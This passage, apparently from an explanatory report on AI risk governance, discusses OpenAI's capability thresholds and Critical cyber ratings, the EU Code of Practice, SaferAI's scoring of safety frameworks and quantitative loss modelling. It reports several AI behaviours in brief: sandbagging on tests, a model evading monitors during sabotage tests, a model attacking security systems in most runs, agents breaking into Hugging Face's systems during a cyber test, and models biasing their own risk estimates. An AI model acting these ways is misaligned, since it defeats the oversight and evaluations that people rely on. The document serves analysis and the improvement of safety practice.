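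OpenAI has since brought back a risk category close to persuasion in a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The policy has risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

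Requiring that a risk be measurable can leave out a risk that makes other ratings unreliable. *Sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance in tests, is one of five "research categories" that OpenAI studies but hasn't given High and Critical thresholds. A model that sandbags could score below the thresholds in the categories that do have them. OpenAI proposes either finding tests that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

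### The first Critical rating

In 2026 OpenAI's models crossed the lines in quick succession:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| 9 July | It releases GPT-5.6, rated High in cybersecurity and biology |
| 7 August | It announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity and judges the safeguards sufficient |
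| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 17 November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical in cybersecurity |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the July models below High in AI self-improvement. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two newest models are High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to reach High in self-improvement. OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, but it rated these models on its April 2025 scale.

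One way for a model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The score may partly reflect memory, because on one task Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given and recalled a different one instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and during it Astra discovered and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, in expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

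This evidence is impressive, but it covers only a few systems, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which required judging that success against a browser and an operating system would carry over to other systems. A company that wanted the looser rating could have defended it with the same results.

OpenAI also used discretion in setting the cut-offs for its biology tests. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, it set the cut-off for possible Critical capability at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says setting the cut-off was "difficult". It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change its thresholds as it learns more. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which altered viral shells will assemble, scoring 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600. If that cut-off had been 0.5, both Astra and GPT-5.6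 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have passed. Passing one test wouldn't automatically make a model Critical, but it would make a lower rating harder to defend.

### From Critical to released

"Critical" now describes what Astra can do before any safeguards, so OpenAI didn't break the 2023 rule by releasing the model. The decision to release it depended on a separate judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of OpenAI's leaders makes a recommendation on this, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

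This second judgement has no levels. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol made an attempt in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI gave no pass mark for either test, so a reader can tell that Astra did better than Sol but not what results would have prevented its release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this criticism of the 2025 text soon after it appeared, saying that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

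The evidence on residual risk was also mixed. One of Astra's safeguards is a system that reads the model's reasoning and can stop suspicious activity, yet Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Six days after release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Under the 2023 scheme, OpenAI would have had to express all this as a rating, such as "critical before safeguards, medium after", which would have been crude but which outsiders could have disputed.

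An instruction in the 2025 framework is similarly hard to check. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused the work on Astra that didn't meet them, while other work continued. This followed the instruction only if the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, and in April 2025 OpenAI had put off defining that standard.

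### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it have to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though developers may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Developers also have to explain how they use the tiers, with a margin for error, to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

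Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm separately. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the Code accepts a risk matrix, a risk score or a probability distribution. Its examples include a one-word score such as "moderate", a matrix entry that combines an unlikely probability with a high impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. A developer can therefore satisfy this part of the Code with the kind of rating that Cox criticised. The matrix with ranges is much more informative than the one-word score, but the Code doesn't require it.

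The Code's most useful addition may be its forecasting requirement. Developers have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and state their assumptions. These forecasts need to be precise to be useful. OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical in cybersecurity about six months after deploying its first High model in that category, and only 29 days after releasing GPT-5.6 with a High rating. A forecast of "within two years" would have been correct but of little help to the engineers who had to build the safeguards.

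### How much risk companies say they accept

A capability threshold depends on an unstated belief about how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 12 AI companies state that belief in their published frameworks. The researchers, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

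*Risk tolerance* here means the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. An invented example is "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our model causes more than 1,000 deaths". The company then needs two linked measurements, one of danger and one of protection. For instance, if a model passes a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks, and the company must use a risk model to show why stopping that share keeps the remaining risk below the tolerance.

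All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no maximum probability for it. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a maximum probability, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily notice if it later accepts more risk.

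Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. So a company that wants to state its tolerance in numbers has no good example among its competitors.

The percentages deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues measured written commitments, which can differ from what a company does, and used a standard that SaferAI's own researchers had helped to propose. Each score is also an average of judgements, so 34% doesn't mean twice as safe as 17%. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework gives a number.

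### Who pays when a rating goes up

Astra's rating placed burdens on both OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer delay to its largest planned training run, and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Some of these measures followed from a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

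The company that bears most of these costs also runs the tests, interprets them and assigns the rating. It can benefit from that position without falsifying anything. Suppose a model is slightly over a threshold, and each reasonable way of running the test has an independent 30% chance of putting it under. A company that runs the test once will wrongly place the model below the threshold 30% of the time. If it runs five versions and relies on the most favourable result, that rises to 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

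The opposite rule, which counts the worst of the five results, reduces this to 0.24% (0.3⁵). OpenAI does something similar on a small scale when it tests both the normal model and a version trained to be helpful without refusing, and reports the higher score. But under this rule, a model slightly below the threshold would trigger a false alarm 83% of the time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, as with weather warnings. If missing a Critical model were 99 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, a company should act once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 1%.

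Thresholds can also move. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues found several companies that measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. If each company may add a little to the existing risk, every release raises the baseline for the next.

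The law may even encourage companies to make vague commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a violation is harder to prove when the commitment is vague. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. Few companies had anyone inside with the independence to object. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

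Astra is evidence against the most cynical version of this argument, since OpenAI gave its own model the highest rating and accepted a delay. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and a Critical rating also advertises a very capable model. After the rating, OpenAI was still free to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient, which is less clearly defined than the rating itself. It decided they were sufficient 25 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

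Outside raters would help most with that second judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement lets more people see the evidence, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

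### The case for a coarse trigger

A two-level threshold is crude, but it can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared the day after the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. That conclusion was enough to bring in stricter controls, so doubt about the rating led to more protection instead of more testing at the old level of security. OpenAI didn't first have to estimate how many attacks Astra might cause or what they would cost, which could have taken months. A company that had to establish a Critical rating before tightening its controls would have had a reason to leave the question open.

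Announcing a trigger in advance also lets outsiders check whether a company does what it said it would. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical 16 months before Astra reached it, so journalists, customers and officials could read what was supposed to happen next. They could check the dates, the restrictions on access and whether OpenAI announced a pause, but not whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems, or how much risk remained on the day of release. A company could fix much of this without estimating probabilities, by naming the systems a model has to defeat, setting the pass marks for its safeguards before testing them, and having someone else run the tests whenever a result falls close to the threshold.

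A published threshold is also hard to weaken unnoticed, as long as earlier versions remain available. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had softened their commitments without a clear justification. They could detect this only by comparing successive versions of a framework.

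## Replacing ratings with probabilities and losses

To state how much risk remains after safeguards, a company needs a probability and an amount of loss. A *quantitative risk model* estimates both, along with their uncertainty. Insurers, banks and nuclear engineers have used such models for decades, and researchers have recently begun to build them for AI.

### Expected losses and exceedance curves

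Suppose one agent has a 50% chance each year of causing a $20,000 loss, and another has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The *expected loss*, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is $10,000 a year for both agents. But a firm with $200,000 in the bank could survive a $20,000 loss but not a $1 million one.

A *probability distribution* of losses gives the probability of every possible loss. A *loss exceedance curve* uses the same information to show, for each amount, the chance of losing more than that. The chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year is zero for the agent with frequent small losses and 1% for the other agent. A manager can compare the curve with a limit such as "at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than $500,000".

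To find its *value at risk*, the firm picks a probability, such as 5%, and uses the curve to look up the loss it has only that chance of exceeding. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes this method for AI and divides the risk into data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and security. It draws on Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method from computer security that estimates how often a threat occurs, how often it succeeds and how much each success costs.

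### The six steps

The most detailed method for AI so far comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the AI companies' safety frameworks. Their main example is crime committed with the help of AI, and the method has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** A scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The team's lists for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are common, plausible or likely to change most with AI.
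2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The chance of success is divided again into the steps of the attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The team uses past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are cheap and easy to repeat on each new model.
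5. **Estimate how AI changes each quantity.** Experts might say how likely a criminal gang is to produce working malware if a particular benchmark task is the hardest its AI can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer picks a value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the damage and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

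In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The annual damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million. If AI raises each of the four quantities by 20%, the damage more than doubles, to $20.7 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. A rater who looked at the four changes separately might reasonably consider each one minor.

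In each run, all the values come from the same expert. Someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing the experts' answers would hide how far apart their totals are. The method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, even though an easier crime should attract more criminals.

The simulation's output also leaves out how much damage varies from year to year. It shows only how unsure the experts are about *average* yearly damage, so it isn't a true loss exceedance curve, though it looks like one. A 90% chance that average yearly damage exceeds $1 billion doesn't mean a 90% chance that next year's damage will. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by a few enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

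### Nine models of cybercrime

The SaferAI team and outside specialists then built nine models, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The models cover scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team measured AI capability with two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

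The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi panel, and nine accepted. These nine assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert estimated ten quantities at each of five levels of AI capability, discussed these 50 estimates with the others and then revised them.

For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists and asking it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked all the answers for implausible values.

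In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage compared with having no AI. An AI that could do every task in the benchmarks raised it further. The increases came from more attackers in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

Expected damage fell in the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' answers, the reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the ranges in these answers were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, and this alone can lower an average. If damage of 1, 2 or 12 is equally likely, the average is 5. If the range shrinks to 1, 2 or 3, the average is 2, although the middle value hasn't changed. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from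 how a language model expresses uncertainty.

Only one scenario had estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, by up to 70%. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without a human panel may therefore be considerably too low.

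The human experts weren't entirely reliable either. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

The models also assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the models more useful for comparing risks and finding where defences would help most. The figures for current AI are more than a year old, so they describe weaker systems than today's.

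### The office agent's MEDIUM as a model

A model of one cell in an office agent's heatmap can be much smaller. The officer rated the cell for messages and loss of privacy MEDIUM because the agent might send a personal file to the wrong customer. Staff approve every message with an attachment, but nothing checks the address.

All the inputs below are invented. The 2% error rate fits the six-week trial, in which the agent would have sent about 120 messages with personal files and had two near misses. A misdirected file costs the firm $2,000 for an apology and staff time in 70% of cases, $20,000 in the 25% that need legal advice, and $200,000 in the 5% that lead to a claim or a lost contract. The average cost per misdirected file is $16,400.

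| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Expected yearly loss over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a personal file | 1,000 a year | 800 to 1,200 | $13,100 to $19,700 |
| Chance that the agent picks the wrong customer | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | $4,100 to $41,000 |
| Chance that staff approve the mistake | 5% | 1% to 50% | $3,300 to $164,000 |
| Average cost of a misdirected file | $16,400 | $5,000 to $50,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 |

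The best guesses give 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 misdirected file a year and an expected loss of $16,400. The last column in each row shows the result of changing one input while keeping the others at their best guesses.

The staff check matters most. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an input's influence depends on the ratio of the top of its range to the bottom. That ratio is 50 for the staff check, 10 for both the error rate and the cost, and only 1.5 for the number of messages. The officer had already recorded the staff check as the weakest assumption, but neither that record nor the MEDIUM rating could show that the expected loss might be ten times higher if staff stopped reading the attachments.

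The firm can measure this input with little effort by planting 100 misaddressed messages among the real ones and blocking any that staff approve. If staff approve 10 of them, their true approval rate for such messages is probably between 5% and 18%, provided nobody knew about the test.

Even this rough answer may be enough for a decision. Suppose a tool that checks addresses costs $5,000 a year and stops 80% of the agent's mistakes before staff see them. If staff caught none of the 20 misdirected files a year, those files would cost the firm $328,000 on average. The tool would prevent 80% of the losses from files that staff would otherwise miss, so it pays for itself if staff miss more than about 2% of misdirected files.

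The next table gives points on the loss exceedance curve, assuming the mistakes are independent. One column uses the best guess for the staff check. The other treats 1%, 5% and 50% as equally likely:

| Loss in one year | Staff miss 5% | Staff miss 1%, 5% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| More than nothing | 63% | 60% |
| More than $10,000 | 26% | 43% |
| More than $100,000 | 5% | 18% |
| More than $250,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
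| *Expected loss* | *$16,400* | *$61,200* |

The middle guess is 5% in both columns, but the expected loss almost quadruples when the model includes the uncertainty. If staff miss half the mistakes, the firm sends out about ten misdirected files a year, and at least one could easily be expensive. A firm that enters only its best guesses will therefore tend to underestimate a risk like this.

### Checking, combining and disputing numbers

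People can notice when a numerical estimate turns out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly statistics don't change, its builders have good reason to review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Reviewers can also check the inputs before any harm occurs. The SaferAI team changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, wrote false justifications for them and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The test covered only one expert and one model, but nobody could run it on a matrix cell containing only the word MEDIUM, because there would be no inputs to check.

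The firm can add expected losses even when the harms share a cause. If it estimates an expected loss for each of its nine cells, it can total them for the agent and compare the sum with the agent's benefits or the price of insurance. Exceedance curves are harder to combine. If two risks each have a 5% chance of costing more than $100,000, the chance that at least one does is between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they happen together.

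Numbers also help people locate a disagreement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the ransomware study with panels of simulated experts based on two other language models. The new panels' probability estimates were close to the human experts', but their ransom estimates were much lower. The question was about victims who pay, and the briefing listed a payment of $550,000 for them. It also listed a 30% chance that a victim pays, and most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. If the panels had answered MEDIUM and HIGH, they would probably have argued about how dangerous ransomware is, without noticing that they had read the question differently.

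### Thin data and false precision

The modellers don't claim that numbers are automatically more accurate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom also work at SaferAI, argue for quantification in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), but they say that quantitative techniques are only as valid as their assumptions. They also warn of *quantitative bias*, the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. A manager who reads "$16,400" may forget that the officer guessed most of the inputs.

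For many AI risks, there is little data for estimating probabilities and losses. Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that no comparable database exists for biological attacks. Experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. There is even less historical data on loss of control over an AI system.

Nobody can test a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, and waiting for one to happen would be too late to help prevent it. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as whether the result changes sharply when an input changes slightly. These checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong. Adding detail may make a model worse, because each extra step needs another number that nobody has. Several experts at their workshop doubted that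 current data justify complex models.

Thin data is a weaker argument for going back to ratings, since a rater who writes HIGH has the same data. An estimate given as a range at least shows the uncertainty, though the range may be too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated experts to predict how AI agents scored on three hacking benchmarks. The average predictions were good, but the experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

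An uncertain model can also support a firm decision. In the office model, the address tool removes 80% of the expected loss, while sending 20% fewer personal files removes 20%. The tool is better whether staff miss 1% of mistakes or 50%, although the total expected loss differs fiftyfold. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of agreement between models can matter more for a decision than an accurate total. The agreement doesn't help with a threshold such as "less than a 1% chance of losing $250,000", which depends on the total.

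### Cost

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A study of five American nuclear power plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts over several years. Even the single ransomware model took its panel weeks or months of intermittent work.

Simulated experts cost much less and can be rerun whenever the evidence changes. However, the method is circular because a language model is estimating the danger of systems like itself. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give biased answers if they detect what the estimates are for. A human panel would help to catch such bias by estimating a sample of the same quantities, an approach the SaferAI team used.

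The office model needs only four inputs and a spreadsheet, so a firm could build it in a day. A day's work is reasonable for a risk that might cost the firm $250,000 but excessive for needless mail in shared inboxes, so the effort involved is a strong objection to modelling every risk.

### Harms without a common unit

A more basic limitation of the office model is that it counts only the firm's money. If a stranger learns of a customer's illness and the customer never complains, the firm would record a loss of $2,000 or less, however much the customer suffered. The number of exposed files is a better measure of the privacy harm, and the firm should report it separately from the dollar loss.

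Discrimination is even harder to quantify. Suppose the office agent answers customers with foreign names less helpfully. The firm could compare how often the agent resolves each group's complaints, but this would miss insulting replies and customers who gave up. Converting the difference into dollars would also suggest that discrimination is acceptable if it's cheap enough. A minimum standard that the agent has to meet, however much money it makes for the firm, suits this harm better.

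Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that discrimination and human rights violations are difficult to capture even with qualitative or semi-quantitative estimates. Rating these harms HIGH instead of giving a dollar figure therefore doesn't solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues also question whether economic, physical and rights-based harms can be added into one total. The SaferAI team measured all nine cybercrime scenarios in dollars for simplicity, and does not claim that its method works for bias or labour-market effects.

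### Between a rating and a model

A firm can make a rating much more informative without building a full model. For the misdirected files, the options look like this:

| Method | What the officer writes | What the reader still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | MEDIUM | How large the risk is |
| Defined bands | 10% to 100% a year; $10,000 to $100,000 per event | Where in the bands the risk lies |
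| Stated range | 0.2 to 10 files a year, best guess 1, depending on the staff check | The chance of a very expensive year |
| Model | The inputs and the exceedance curve | Harms that the model leaves out |

Defined bands suit a long list of risks that assessors know little about. An assessor who can't choose between 2% and 5% can often still rule out 0.01%. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues summarise, use a matrix with ten levels of risk and bands that span orders of magnitude. They estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. But the bands in the table allow an expected loss anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000 a year, and that range is too wide to decide whether a $5,000 tool is worth buying.

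Giving a range takes little more effort than giving a rating, and it shows how sure the officer is. The officer should say what the ends of the range mean, because the lowest and highest values the officer can imagine can be very different from the ends of a range the officer is 90% sure of. The officer should also name the assumption that matters most, for example "up to 10 files a year if staff stop checking".

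The most practical approach for most firms is to rate every risk quickly and model only the few that matter most. Touzet and colleagues recommend something similar, using scenarios to decide which quantities to estimate first. Firms need to choose carefully which risks to model, because modelling only those rated HIGH carries over the matrix's errors. The corrupted payment records, for example, were rated LOW despite their severity, so nobody would look at them again.

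A better screen uses the original likelihood and severity judgements instead of the final rating. The officer could keep every event of High severity, and any event with High likelihood and at least Medium severity, since small losses can add up. This keeps five of the nine events, including the payment records. The officer can then skip events where the decision is already obvious, such as the personnel folder that the firm has blocked, and model those where a plausible change in the numbers would change the firm's decision.

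### Do better estimates lead to better decisions?

Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, and cite evidence that it has reduced risks in finance and insurance. This record is encouraging, but nuclear power and aviation also improved their equipment, training and inspections, so it's hard to say how much the models contributed. In finance, banks relied heavily on value at risk, a model-based estimate of potential losses, before the 2008 financial crisis.

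The AI studies tested estimates. The SaferAI team checked whether an expert noticed false inputs, and Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated experts with human panels and benchmark scores. Neither study tested whether managers choose better safeguards with a risk model than with a heatmap. The case for ratings has the same gap, since even the flood-risk experiments tested understanding rather than decisions.

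Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance and compare them with the results, which would test their estimates much better than agreement among experts does. To test whether a model of probabilities and losses leads to better decisions than ratings do, researchers could give teams of managers the same AI agent and safety budget, provide some teams with ratings and others with the model, and count the incidents that each team's chosen safeguards prevent in a simulated year.
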